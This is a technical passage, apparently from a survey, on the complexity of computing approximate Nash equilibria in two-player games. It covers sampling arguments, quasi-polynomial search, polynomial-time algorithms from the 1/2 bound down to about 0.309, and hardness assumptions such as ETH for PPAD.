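When all payoffs are positive and of similar size, additive and relative error are nearly equivalent. If every payoff is between 1 and 2, an additive error of ε is a relative error of at most ε, so the quasi-polynomial algorithm also works for relative error. Daskalakis left open the case of payoffs between 0 and 1, where the best payoff can still be close to zero, but expected it to be hard as well.

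His theorem is about equilibria in which every action a player uses must have a payoff within a fraction ε of the best. A weaker condition requires this only of each player's average payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm by Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi meets the weaker condition with ε = 0.5 in games with positive payoffs. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjecture that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even nearly all the gates of a generalized circuit. They show that if this is true, finding an equilibrium under the weaker condition is also PPAD-complete for some constant ε.

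## Why a constant error can be reached in quasi-polynomial time

The quasi-polynomial algorithm for constant errors exhaustively searches very simple strategies. It works because every game, however large, has an approximate equilibrium that uses only a few actions. *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) proved this as follows.

**Theorem.** For any ε > 0, every two-player game with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses at random from a list of k actions, where k is of order (log n)/ε². Each player's payoff is within ε of what that player gets in an exact equilibrium.

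A list may contain an action more than once. An action that appears three times on a list of 100 has probability 0.03.

### The sampling argument

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium (x, y), which exists by Nash's theorem, though we don't know what it is. We draw k rows independently at random according to x, and let x′ be the strategy that picks uniformly from this list. We draw k columns from y in the same way to get y′. The following argument is a little shorter than the original and gives a well-supported equilibrium directly.

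1. Fix one row. Its payoff against y′ is the average of k independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value of each is the row's payoff against y. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, bounds the probability that the average misses its expected value by more than ε/2. The bound is $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$.
2. There are n rows and n columns, so 2n payoffs could miss. The probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is below 1 as soon as
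$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$
3. Some draw therefore changes none of the 2n payoffs by more than ε/2. Take that draw. An equilibrium strategy uses only best responses, so every row on the list paid at least as much against y as any other row did. Against y′ it may pay up to ε/2 less, and another row may pay up to ε/2 more. Every row on the list is therefore within ε of the best row. The same holds for the columns.

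So (x′, y′) is an ε-well-supported equilibrium, and its regret is at most ε. The payoffs also stay close to their equilibrium values. Each row on the list has exactly the equilibrium payoff against y, so its payoff against y′ is within ε/2 of that value, and the same holds for the average over the list.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives k = 67 samples. Each of the 2,000 payoffs then falls outside its allowed margin with probability at most 0.00046, so the probability that at least one does is at most 0.92. At least 8% of draws therefore work. With 100 samples, the bound falls to 0.015, so nearly every draw works.

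The proof does not depend on the size of the equilibrium's support. If x spreads its probability over all 1,000 rows, x′ assigns zero probability to more than 900 of them, so the two distributions are far apart. But x′ only has to give each of the opponent's actions roughly the same payoff as x does.

### The constant in the original bound

Lipton and colleagues state the theorem with $k \ge 12\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. Their proof compares each row with the payoff that the sampled pair earns, so they must also bound the error in that payoff, and they add the probability that this error is too large once for each of the $2n$ actions. The sum is below 1 only for $n \ge 66$, but the theorem also holds for smaller games because $2\ln(4n) < 12\ln n$ for every $n \ge 2$.

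| ε | n = 1,000, original bound | n = 1,000, shorter argument | n = 1,000,000, original bound | n = 1,000,000, shorter argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 332 | 67 | 664 | 122 |
| 0.3 | 922 | 185 | 1,843 | 338 |
| 0.1 | 8,290 | 1,659 | 16,579 | 3,041 |

At ε = 0.1, both bounds for the smaller game exceed each player's 1,000 actions, so the theorem gives no useful limit. In the larger game, 3,041 samples are about 0.3% of the actions. Multiplying n by a thousand less than doubles k, but dividing ε by five multiplies k by 25.

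The logarithm comes entirely from the 2n possible deviations. If we ignore whether anyone wants to deviate and only want two simple strategies that give both players nearly the same payoffs as some given pair, we have to control two averages instead of 2n. Lipton and colleagues show that 5/ε² samples are then enough for any n. They suggest that two players could sign a treaty to use only these strategies. Each could detect a violation by the other and respond by changing strategy.

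The theorem also holds for more players. With r players, Lipton and colleagues use $3r^2\ln(r^2n)/\varepsilon^2$ samples per player, which is still logarithmic in n if r is fixed. Some three-player games have only irrational equilibria, but they still have approximate equilibria in which every probability is a multiple of 1/k.

Sampling was already in use before 2003. Ingo Althöfer showed in 1994 that any mixed strategy can be replaced by one that uses only O(log n/ε²) actions and changes each payoff by at most ε, and *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives a deterministic algorithm for finding the smaller strategy. Lipton and Neal Young had independently used sampling for zero-sum games. But reducing a strategy this way requires the full strategy as input, so it can't find an unknown equilibrium.

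### The search

The algorithm gets around this by trying every possible list. It goes through all pairs of lists of length k, computes the 2n expected payoffs for each pair and stops when both regrets are at most ε. By the theorem, it must succeed. There are at most $n^k$ lists per player and checking a pair takes about 2kn additions, so the running time is

$$n^{2k} \cdot 2kn \;=\; n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

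For constant ε, this running time is quasi-polynomial. Lipton and colleagues believed their algorithm was the first to find approximate equilibria in less than exponential time.

The algorithm is useless for games of ordinary size. The following table compares the number of pairs of lists at ε = 0.3 with the roughly $2.6^n$ steps needed to find an exact equilibrium. The number of pairs is smaller than $n^{2k}$ because order doesn't matter within a list.

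| n | k | Pairs of lists | $2.6^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 185 | $10^{443}$ | $10^{415}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 338 | $10^{2{,}637}$ | about $10^{415{,}000}$ |

With a thousand actions, the search for an approximate equilibrium takes longer than computing an exact one. At ε = 0.5 the search has to check only $10^{215}$ pairs, but polynomial-time algorithms already reach that error. The algorithm is important for what it implies about the problem's difficulty as n grows.

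The search can also come close to maximizing the players' total payoff, a requirement that typically makes the exact problem NP-complete. If the search runs to the end instead of stopping at the first success, it lists every ε-approximate equilibrium of this simple form, and we can pick the one with the highest total payoff. Sampling from the best exact equilibrium changes each player's payoff by at most ε/2, so the total we find is at most ε below that of the best exact equilibrium, and may even be higher.

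### Why fewer than log n actions are not enough

The search would take polynomial time if a constant number of actions per player were always enough. Two actions per player are enough for a regret of 1/2, but no constant number is enough for any smaller regret. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, report that Althöfer found zero-sum games in which strategies that use fewer than about log n actions cannot bring the regret below 1/4, and that Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi raised this bound to 1/2.

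A hiding game shows where both numbers come from. The row player hides in one of ℓ places, and the column player searches s of them. The hider earns 1 if the searcher misses, and the searcher earns 1 otherwise. Each set of s places has its own column, so n is the number of such sets, and we can copy rows until the table is square.

1. A hider who picks a place evenly at random escapes with probability 1 − s/ℓ, whatever the searcher does. The hider's best payoff is therefore always at least that.
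2. Suppose the hider uses at most s places. Some column covers all of them, and the searcher could earn 1 by playing it.
3. Let a be the probability that the hider actually escapes. The searcher earns 1 − a, so the searcher's regret is a. The hider's regret is at least 1 − s/ℓ − a.
4. The two regrets add up to at least 1 − s/ℓ, so one of them is at least half of that.

If the searcher covers half the places, a regret below 1/4 requires the hider to use more than s places. With ℓ = 20 and s = 10, the game has 184,756 columns and the hider needs at least 11 places. If the searcher covers a smaller fraction, the threshold moves towards 1/2. When the searcher covers a tenth of the places, any regret below 0.45 requires more than s places:

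| Places | Searched at once | Columns | Places the hider must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 190 | 3 |
| 40 | 4 | 91,390 | 5 |
| 80 | 8 | about 29 billion | 9 |

Doubling the number of places roughly squares n and nearly doubles how many of them the hider must use. So the required number grows like log n, with a factor that shrinks as the regret approaches 1/2.

The factor 1/ε² is necessary too. Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves this for zero-sum games whose payoffs are random 0s and 1s. In such a game, a player who mixes evenly over all the actions gets close to the average payoff. If the column player uses only s columns, each row restricted to those columns is a sequence of s coin flips, and the chance that its mean exceeds the average payoff by a margin proportional to ε is about $e^{-c\varepsilon^2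 s}$ for some constant c. There are n rows, so if s is much smaller than log n/ε², many rows exceed the average by that margin, and the row player can exploit the column player by mixing over them. The paper shows that this happens for every choice of s columns at once. Its bound matches the sampling theorem up to a constant factor when ε is below 1/10 and log n/ε² is somewhat smaller than √n.

Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, study games in which every ε-approximate equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of one particular exact equilibrium. The distance is the amount of probability that a player would have to move between actions. Matching pennies is such a game, with Δ only slightly larger than ε. Stability reduces the number of actions needed to about Δ² times the number for general games, ignoring a factor logarithmic in 1/Δ, but the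 number still grows with log n in some stable games. For every Δ up to 1/2, they construct a game that is stable at ε = Δ²/32 and in which every ε-approximate equilibrium uses at least $(1-\Delta)\log_2 n$ actions.

For well-supported equilibria, no constant number of actions is always enough, even when the allowed error is very large. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou conjectured a property of directed graphs that would imply that every win-lose game has a 2/3-well-supported equilibrium with at most three actions per player. *Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) disproved the conjecture using a result from number theory. It showed that for every error below 1 and every constant k, there is a win-lose game in which every well-supported equilibrium with that error uses more than k actions.

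These bounds apply to the search over short lists, not to the problem. The hiding game and Klein and Young's random games are zero-sum, so linear programming solves them exactly in polynomial time. An algorithm for general games could also quickly reach a regret below 1/2 by returning strategies with many actions.

### What the search implies for hardness

Suppose that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium were PPAD-complete for some constant ε. There would then be a polynomial-time reduction that turns an End-of-the-Line instance of size m into a game with at most $m^c$ actions, for some constant c. Running the search on that game would take

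$$n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)} \;\le\; 2^{O(c^2(\log m)^2/\varepsilon^2)}$$

steps, which is quasi-polynomial in m, so all of PPAD would have quasi-polynomial algorithms.

The running time is still quasi-polynomial if the error shrinks slowly as n grows. If ε = 1/log n, the exponent log n/ε² is (log n)³. For any error of the form 1/(log n)^a with a fixed a, the exponent is still a power of log n.

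For somewhat smaller errors, PPAD-completeness would have a weaker consequence, but still an unlikely one. One such error is $\varepsilon = 2^{-\sqrt{\log_2 n}}$, which is about 0.001 when n = 2¹⁰⁰. It shrinks faster than any 1/(log n)^a but more slowly than any $n^{-c}$. The search then takes at most about $2^{n^{0.01}}$ steps once n is large enough, and the same holds for any positive exponent in place of 0.01. If the problem were PPAD-complete at this error, End-of-the-Line would take time far below $2^m$, contradicting the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, which assumes that End-of-the-Line takes time close to $2^m$.

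If ETH for PPAD is true, the theorem that the problem is PPAD-complete at error $n^{-c}$ for every c > 0 therefore goes as far as a polynomial-time reduction can. The search doesn't contradict the theorem, because the padded games are so large. At error $N^{-0.1}$, padding turns a game with n actions into one with N = n¹²⁰ actions. The search then needs lists longer than $N^{0.2}$ = n²⁴ actions, so it is much slower than solving the original game by brute force.

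A proof of hardness at constant error has to produce a game of more than polynomial size. If an End-of-the-Line instance of size m becomes a game with $n = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions, then $n^{\log_2 n} = 2^m$, and an algorithm much faster than the quasi-polynomial search would solve End-of-the-Line in much less than $2^m$ steps. For m = 10,000, the game has 2¹⁰⁰ actions per player. Writing it down takes far more than polynomial time but far less than $2^m$, so the reduction does not prove PPAD-completeness, but it does give a lower bound under ETH for PPAD. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* gives a reduction of nearly this size for a small constant error.

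The gates and gadgets from the earlier proofs can't produce such a reduction on their own, because they need an error that shrinks with the number of nodes. The reduction must therefore pack many nodes into a single action and start from a problem that remains hard when a small fraction of the nodes have wrong values.

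## What polynomial-time algorithms can reach

The exhaustive search over short lists of actions reaches any constant regret in quasi-polynomial time. Polynomial-time algorithms exist only for fairly large constants. The simplest has three steps and guarantees a regret of at most 1/2.

### A reply to a reply

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou published this algorithm in 2006:

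1. Pick any row i.
2. Find a column j that is a best reply to i.
3. Find a row k that is a best reply to j.

The row player then plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player always plays j. Against j, k is optimal and i earns at most 1 less, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The row player plays i only half the time, so its regret is at most 1/2. For the column player, j is optimal against i, and another column earns at most 1 more than j against k. The column player faces k only half the time, so its regret is also at most 1/2.

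In matching pennies, suppose i is heads for the matcher. The mismatcher's best reply is tails, and the matcher's best reply to tails is tails. In the algorithm's output, the matcher therefore mixes heads and tails evenly and the mismatcher plays tails. The mismatcher has no regret, since heads and tails both give it 0.5. The matcher earns 0.5 but could earn 1 by always playing tails, so its regret is exactly 1/2.

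The algorithm's output uses at most two actions for one player and one for the other. An algorithm that guarantees an error below 1/2 must be able to return strategies with many actions, because no constant number of actions is enough for every game. The same three researchers reached an error of 0.382 by combining sampling with linear programming. Hartwig Bosse, Jaroslaw Byrka and Evangelos Markakis then reached 0.364 by starting from the equilibrium of a related zero-sum game and adjusting it.

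### Making the larger regret smaller

Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis approached the problem by minimizing a function f(x, y), the larger of the two players' regrets, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. Their method starts at any pair of strategies and repeatedly makes small changes that lower f. When one player's strategy is fixed, f is a convex function of the other's, and linear programming can minimize it. But f is not convex in both strategies together, so the descent may stop at a stationary point, where no small change lowers f even though f is still well above zero.

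*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) describes one round of the method as follows, where δ is a small accuracy that the user chooses.

1. Make the regrets equal. If the row player's regret is larger, keep y fixed and use a linear program to find the x that makes this regret as small as possible without falling below the column player's. If the column player's is larger, do the reverse.
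2. Use another linear program to find the pair (x′, y′) towards which f falls fastest.
3. If f falls at a rate of δ or less, stop. Otherwise, move a fraction δ/(δ + 2) of the way towards (x′, y′) and start again.

Linear programming works in the second step because a short move changes each player's expected payoff by an amount that is linear in x′ and y′. Only actions that are already best replies can be best after a very short move, so the rate of change of f is the largest of finitely many linear functions.

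We can run one round on the output of the three-step algorithm, where the matcher's regret is 0.5 and the mismatcher's is 0. If the mismatcher keeps playing tails and the matcher plays heads with probability p below 1/2, the matcher's regret is p and the mismatcher's is 1 − 2p. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the first step lowers f to 1/3. The second step computes the direction in which f falls fastest, which is towards the pair where the matcher plays heads with probability 4/9 and the mismatcher always plays heads. Moving a tenth of the way there gives regrets of 0.276 for the matcher and 0.280 for the mismatcher.

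The number of rounds is polynomial in 1/δ, and the method stops at a nearly stationary pair, which we call $(x_s, y_s)$.

### What a stationary point guarantees

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solution proves that the first has no better solution. At a stationary point, the dual of the program in step 2 yields a mixture w of the row player's best replies to $y_s$, a mixture z of the column player's best replies to $x_s$, and a weight P between 0 and 1. Write A(x, y) and B(x, y) for the expected payoffs of the row player and the column player. Then for every pair (x′, y′),

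$$\begin{aligned} f(x_s,y_s) \le{}& P\,[A(w,y') - A(x',y_s) - A(x_s,y') + A(x_s,y_s)] \\ &+ (1-P)\,[B(x',z) - B(x',y_s) - B(x_s,y') + B(x_s,y_s)] + \delta. \end{aligned}$$

We may substitute any pair we like. With $(x_s, z)$ the second bracket is zero, and with $(w, y_s)$ the first bracket is zero. This leaves

$$f(x_s,y_s) \le P\lambda + \delta, \qquad f(x_s,y_s) \le (1-P)\mu + \delta,$$

where $\lambda = A(w,z) - A(x_s,z)$ and $\mu = B(w,z) - B(w,y_s)$. One bound grows with P and the other shrinks. Whatever P is, the smaller of them is at most λμ/(λ + μ), apart from δ.

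Neither λ nor μ can exceed 1, so the regret at a stationary point is at most 1/2. If it is close to 1/2, then λ and μ are both close to 1, so both players earn nearly 1 at (w, z) and neither can gain much by deviating. In general, the regret at (w, z) is at most 1 − min(λ, μ). If λ = μ, the better of the two pairs has a regret of at most 1/3.

The difficult cases have unequal λ and μ. When λ is smaller, Tsaknakis and Spirakis let the row player play w while the column player plays z with probability q and $y_s$ otherwise. Since w is a best reply to $y_s$, the row player's regret comes only from z and is at most q(1 − λ). The column player's regret is at most 1 − qμ, because z earns μ more against w than $y_s$ does, and therefore at least μ. The two bounds are equal when q = 1/(1 + μ − λ).

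| Pair of strategies | Bound on the larger regret | λ = μ = 2/3 | λ = 0.6, μ = 1 | λ = 0.5825, μ = 0.8128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_s, y_s)$ | λμ/(λ + μ) | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| (w, z) | 1 − min(λ, μ) | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| w against the mixture of z and $y_s$ | (1 − λ)/(1 + μ − λ) | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.339 |

The last column is the worst case, which gives the method's guarantee of 0.3393 + δ. This was the best known guarantee for about 15 years. Zhaohua Chen and co-authors showed in 2021 that the analysis is tight, so the method needed new candidate strategies to do better.

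### Reaching 1/3

Deligkas and colleagues keep the descent and add one more strategy. Suppose again that λ is the smaller of the two. Let ŷ be the even mixture of $y_s$ and z, and let ŵ be the row player's best reply to ŷ. Let t be the amount by which ŵ earns more than w against ŷ, and let v be the amount by which ŵ earns less than w against $y_s$. Since ŷ is half $y_s$ and half z, ŵ earns v + 2t more than w against z.

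- **If v + t is large,** ŵ does much better than w against z. The row player mixes w and ŵ, the column player plays z, and with the right proportions both earn at least (λ + μ)/2. Their regrets are then at most 1 − (λ + μ)/2. The stationary point's regret is at most (λ + μ)/4, apart from δ. If λ + μ is above 4/3 the new pair has a regret below 1/3, and otherwise the stationary point is good enough.
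- **If v + t is small,** then t is small, so w is nearly a best reply to ŷ. The earlier analysis allowed the row player a regret of up to (1 − λ)/2 there. A mixture of ŷ and z therefore gives a better guarantee than before.
- **If the column player gains little from z over $y_s$ when the row player plays ŵ,** the proportions needed when v + t is large may not exist. But substituting $(\hat w, y_s)$ into the long inequality then gives a new and lower bound on the regret at the stationary point.

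At the worst values of λ and μ in the table, v + t counts as large if it is at least 0.115. The new pair has a regret of about 0.30 when v + t is large and at most about 0.32 when it is small. The guarantee over all values of λ and μ is 1/3 + δ.

### Below 1/3

The analysis of this algorithm is tight as well. Li and Li (2026) write in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* that the weakness of a best reply is that it considers only one player's payoffs. They instead fix one player's strategy and choose the other's to minimize the larger of the two players' regrets. In the matching pennies example, this means fixing tails for the mismatcher and choosing p = 1/3. The minimization is a linear program, and its dual gives another strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed.

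Their algorithm has no parameters to tune apart from the accuracy:

1. Run the descent to get $x_s$, $y_s$, w and z.
2. Fix w and choose the column player's strategy. Separately, fix z and choose the row player's. The two duals give new strategies $w_1$ and $z_1$.
3. Do the same with $w_1$ and $z_1$ fixed.
4. Let the row player mix $x_s$ with w and the column player mix $y_s$ with z, and find the two proportions that make the larger regret smallest.
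5. Of the four pairs from steps 2 and 3 and the one from step 4, return the pair with the smallest regret.

The proof assumes that all five pairs have a regret above some number r and looks for a contradiction. Take the pair that results from fixing w, and let F be its larger regret. The dual supplies a weight η between 0 and 1 such that, for every column strategy y′,

$$F \le \eta\,[A(w_1,y') - A(w,y')] + (1-\eta)\cdot(\text{column player's regret at } (w,y')).$$

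If y′ is a best reply to w, the column player has no regret and F is at most η. If y′ is $y_s$, the first bracket is not positive because w is a best reply to $y_s$, so F is at most 1 − η. If F exceeds r, then η lies between r and 1 − r.

Li and Li make many such substitutions, putting the strategies from one step into the inequalities from another. They eliminate the payoffs, the mixing proportions and the regret at the stationary point. The remaining inequalities involve r and five weights, which are P and one like η for each of the four pairs from steps 2 and 3. A numerical search suggested that these inequalities can all hold only when r is at most about 0.30954. Exact computer calculations then proved that no five weights satisfy them for any r between that number and 1/3. The algorithm therefore guarantees a regret of about 0.30954 + δ for games of any size. Nobody has shown that its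 regret can be that high, because the weights that satisfy the inequalities at 0.30954 may not come from any game.

A preprint by Davit Gondauri, which reported a guarantee only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3, prompted this work. In November 2026, *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) listed a further guarantee of about 0.30919, the lowest so far for general two-player games.

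### Finding algorithms with language models

Li and Li used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to propose and refine candidate algorithms, develop the proof and write the programs that check it. Their method builds on LegoNE, a system that Hanyu Li, Dongchen Li and Xiaotie Deng presented in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Nature Communications, 2026).

An algorithm in LegoNE is a short program made of building blocks. The three-step algorithm uses four: pick a strategy, take a best reply, take another best reply, and mix two strategies evenly. Each block comes with facts about its output, such as that a best reply earns at least as much as any other strategy. An analyzer applies these facts to the strategies in the program and replaces each expected payoff with an unknown number between 0 and 1. The largest regret consistent with the facts is an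 upper bound on the algorithm's regret in every game, and the size of the problem that must be solved to find it does not depend on the number of actions. For the three-step algorithm, the bound is 1/2. The bound may be higher than an algorithm's true worst-case regret, because some combinations of payoffs that satisfy the facts may not occur in any game.

A language model can then try combinations of blocks, and the analyzer computes each combination's guarantee. This improved the best guarantee for three-player games from 0.6 to 0.5, again apart from δ. The 0.6 came from applying a general rule, which turns a guarantee of α for k players into 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players, to the two-player guarantee of α = 1/3.

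In the LegoNE experiments, people fixed the blocks and the rules of analysis in advance. Codex could also add blocks and change the method of proof. Li and Li write that the proof is already too complex for them to handle reliably without such tools.

### Symmetric games

A game is symmetric if the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. Every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, but finding one exactly is PPAD-complete. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches a regret of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2} + \delta$, or about 0.293, using only zero-sum games.

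They first find the strategy x that minimizes what they call the saddle gap, which is the most that any action earns against x minus the least that x earns against any action. Minimizing it amounts to solving a zero-sum game, so linear programming can find x. If both players use x, each player's regret is at most the saddle gap, because x earns at least as much against itself as against the action it does worst against.

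Let v be the smallest possible gap and ε the regret we want. If v is at most ε, then x is good enough. If v is larger, the opponent's optimal strategy in the zero-sum game contains a strategy a that earns at least 2v against itself. Payoffs are at most 1, so if both players use a, their regret is at most 1 − 2v, which is below 1 − 2ε. With ε = 1/3, the regret is at most 1/3 in both cases.

To do better, Jaillet and Farina use the fact that strategy a also earns at least v against every action. They mix a small amount of another strategy into a, which they choose by solving a zero-sum game among the actions that are nearly best replies. One such adjustment guarantees an error of at most 0.323, and at most 13 adjustments guarantee 0.3. The guarantee approaches 0.293 as the number of adjustments grows.

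This does not help with general games. We can turn any two-player game into a symmetric one by letting each player choose between the two roles, but the probability of each role then scales down the regret. Correcting for that scaling multiplies the error bound by at least four.

### Well-supported equilibria

For well-supported equilibria, the best polynomial-time guarantee is 1/2 + δ. The algorithms for regret don't carry over because they give some probability to strategies that may be poor. In matching pennies, the three-step algorithm has the matcher play heads half the time against an opponent who always plays tails. Heads gives the matcher 0 and tails gives 1, so the well-supported error is 1, the worst possible.

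The first algorithm solved a single linear program and guaranteed an error of at most 2/3. Two more complicated algorithms lowered this only to 0.6608 and 0.6528. Deligkas and colleagues reach 1/2 + δ with a simpler algorithm. It solves two zero-sum games, one for each payoff table, in which the opponent tries only to minimize the player's payoff. Let a and b be the payoffs that the row and column players can guarantee themselves.

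1. If a and b are both at most 1/2, each player uses the strategy that holds the other's payoff down. No action then pays more than 1/2, so none can be more than 1/2 below the best.
2. Otherwise, suppose a is the larger. The column player uses the strategy that holds the row player to a. Every row in the row player's own zero-sum strategy still pays a, which is more than 1/2, so the row player may use any mixture of these rows. A linear program looks for a mixture against which no column pays more than 1/2.
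3. If there is no such mixture, Deligkas and colleagues prove that some pair of strategies uses only actions that pay at least 1/2. Since no action pays more than 1, this pair is 1/2-well-supported. An exhaustive search over short lists finds one nearly as good.

The lists in the last case do not grow with n, because only the actions on them, rather than all n actions, need to keep a payoff of at least 1/2 − δ. A list of about 2 ln(1/δ)/δ² actions is enough, or 461 actions when δ = 0.1. The search may then have to check about $n^{922}$ pairs of lists, so it runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use in practice.

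All three cases rely only on whether payoffs are above or below 1/2, so the argument gives nothing better than 1/2.

### The gap between algorithms and hardness

An algorithm for one error also works for every larger error, so there is a single threshold above which the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For regret in two-player games, known algorithms show that this threshold is at most 0.30919. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if ETH for PPAD is true, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches a certain positive constant error, but Deligkas and colleagues describe that constant as "very small, yet unspecified".

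For an error of 0.1, for example, the best known algorithm is the quasi-polynomial search, and nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible. The gap is wider for well-supported equilibria. The same lower bound applies to them, because every well-supported equilibrium also has small regret, but the known polynomial-time algorithms only get the error down to 1/2.

With more players, the problem is hard even at much larger errors. Deng and colleagues prove that for every constant error below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, again under ETH for PPAD. Their reduction turns a two-player game with a small error into a game with more players and a larger error, so it does not raise the error at which two-player games are known to be hard.

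Since 2008, the guaranteed error for general two-player games has fallen by only about 0.03. The later algorithms keep Tsaknakis and Spirakis's descent and improve the steps after it stops. Li and Li also tried to get below 0.3 with Codex, but prolonged work did not produce a proof, mainly because the attempted proofs became too complex.

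## The assumptions behind the finer lower bounds

Nobody has proved unconditionally that reaching a small constant regret takes more than polynomial time, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Researchers therefore prove lower bounds that hold if some other problem is hard. For errors of the form $n^{-c}$, it is enough to assume that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. For constant errors, the lower bounds need an assumption about how long End-of-the-Line takes.

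### Why the exact running time matters

A reduction to games with a constant error has to produce games with about $n = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions for an End-of-the-Line instance of size m. If End-of-the-Line took $m^{\log m}$ steps, PPAD would have no polynomial-time algorithm, but for large m, solving the instance directly would be faster than writing down the game. A fast algorithm for games would therefore not contradict the hardness of PPAD.

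Now suppose that End-of-the-Line takes $2^{m^\alpha}$ steps for some α between 0 and 1. Since $m = (\log n)^2$, solving the game must take about

$$2^{m^\alpha} = 2^{(\log n)^{2\alpha}} = n^{(\log n)^{2\alpha-1}}$$

steps. The exponent grows with n only if α is above 1/2. The table shows what this means for m = 1,000,000, where the game has $n = 2^{1000}$ actions.

| Time for End-of-the-Line | Steps at m = 1,000,000 | As a power of n | General lower bound for the game |
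|---|---|---|---|
| $2^m$ | $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ | $n^{1000}$ | $n^{\log n}$ |
| $2^{m^{3/4}}$ | $2^{31{,}623}$ | $n^{31.6}$ | $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$ |
| $2^{\sqrt m}$ | $2^{1000}$ | $n$ | nothing useful |
| $m^{\log m}$ | $2^{397}$ | $n^{0.4}$ | nothing useful |

Babichenko and colleagues remark that, in their reduction, any α above 1/2 is enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. For the lower bound to match the exhaustive search over short lists, α has to be essentially 1.

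### The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD

ETH for PPAD, which Babichenko and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the conjecture that End-of-the-Line takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$ steps, where m is the size of the circuits S and P. The tilde allows for polylogarithmic factors, so the conjectured minimum is $2^{m/(\log m)^c}$ steps for some constant c.

ETH for PPAD assumes a lower bound close to the strongest that could be true. If vertex names have k bits, walking along the path takes at most $2^k$ steps. An instance whose circuit has $m = k^2$ gates therefore takes at most about $2^{\sqrt m}$ steps, which is too few to satisfy the assumption. ETH for PPAD requires instances whose circuits have only a few more gates than the names have bits, and on which no algorithm is much faster than walking the path.

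The main evidence is the exponential lower bound for algorithms that can only query S and P. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein cites it as the reason a refutation seems unlikely. But an algorithm given the circuits for S and P can also read them. In satisfiability, an algorithm that can only ask whether a given assignment works may have to try all $2^n$ of them, while algorithms that read the formula do better. The query bound shows only that a faster algorithm would have to use the structure of S and P.

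Rubinstein also showed that any End-of-the-Line instance can be converted, with only a linear increase in size, into one whose circuits have a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. So an algorithm that worked only for such shallow circuits could be used to solve the general problem.

### Evidence from cryptography

Cryptographers have tried to build hard paths on purpose, as Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen did in 2015, developing an idea of Abbott, Kane and Valiant. Each point on their path consists of a number i and a signature for i, which only someone with a secret key can compute. A program that contains the key checks the signature on a point and outputs i + 1 with its signature. Publishing this program would reveal the key, so they first obfuscate it, rewriting it so that it still works but its text doesn't give the key away.

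Anyone can now move one step forward, but jumping to the end would require signing the last number. End-of-the-Line also needs a circuit that steps backward, so the construction stores a small, carefully chosen set of earlier points, which makes every step reversible. Finding the end is then hard if the obfuscation and the signatures are secure enough.

Secure obfuscation is a strong assumption. In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang derived the hardness of PPAD from a more standard one, that learning with errors is subexponentially hard, meaning that it takes time at least $2^{\lambda^c}$ for some c > 0, where λ is the size of the problem. Learning with errors is the problem of solving a system of linear equations in which each equation is slightly wrong, and much of modern encryption relies on its difficulty. The path in their construction follows the stages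 of a long calculation, and each vertex includes a short proof that the work so far is correct.

These results are good reasons to believe that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but they don't support the near-exponential estimate. The circuits perform cryptographic operations, so they are much larger than the key. If breaking a key of λ bits took $2^\lambda$ steps and the circuits had $m = \lambda^3$ gates, End-of-the-Line would take $2^{m^{1/3}}$ steps, which is less than the $2^{\sqrt m}$ needed for a lower bound at constant error.

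### Limits that need no assumption

Some lower bounds need no unproven assumptions because they apply only to restricted algorithms. For example, an algorithm may be allowed to learn about the game only by querying the payoffs at one combination of actions at a time. A game with $n$ players who each have two actions has $2^n$ combinations. Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium with a small constant error takes $2^{\Omega(n)}$ such queries, even if a small fraction of the players may have large regret.

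In another model, each player knows only their own payoffs, and difficulty is measured by the number of bits the players must exchange. Deng and colleagues describe a result by Babichenko and Rubinstein that this number is also exponential in the number of players, again for a constant error and with a small fraction of exceptions allowed.

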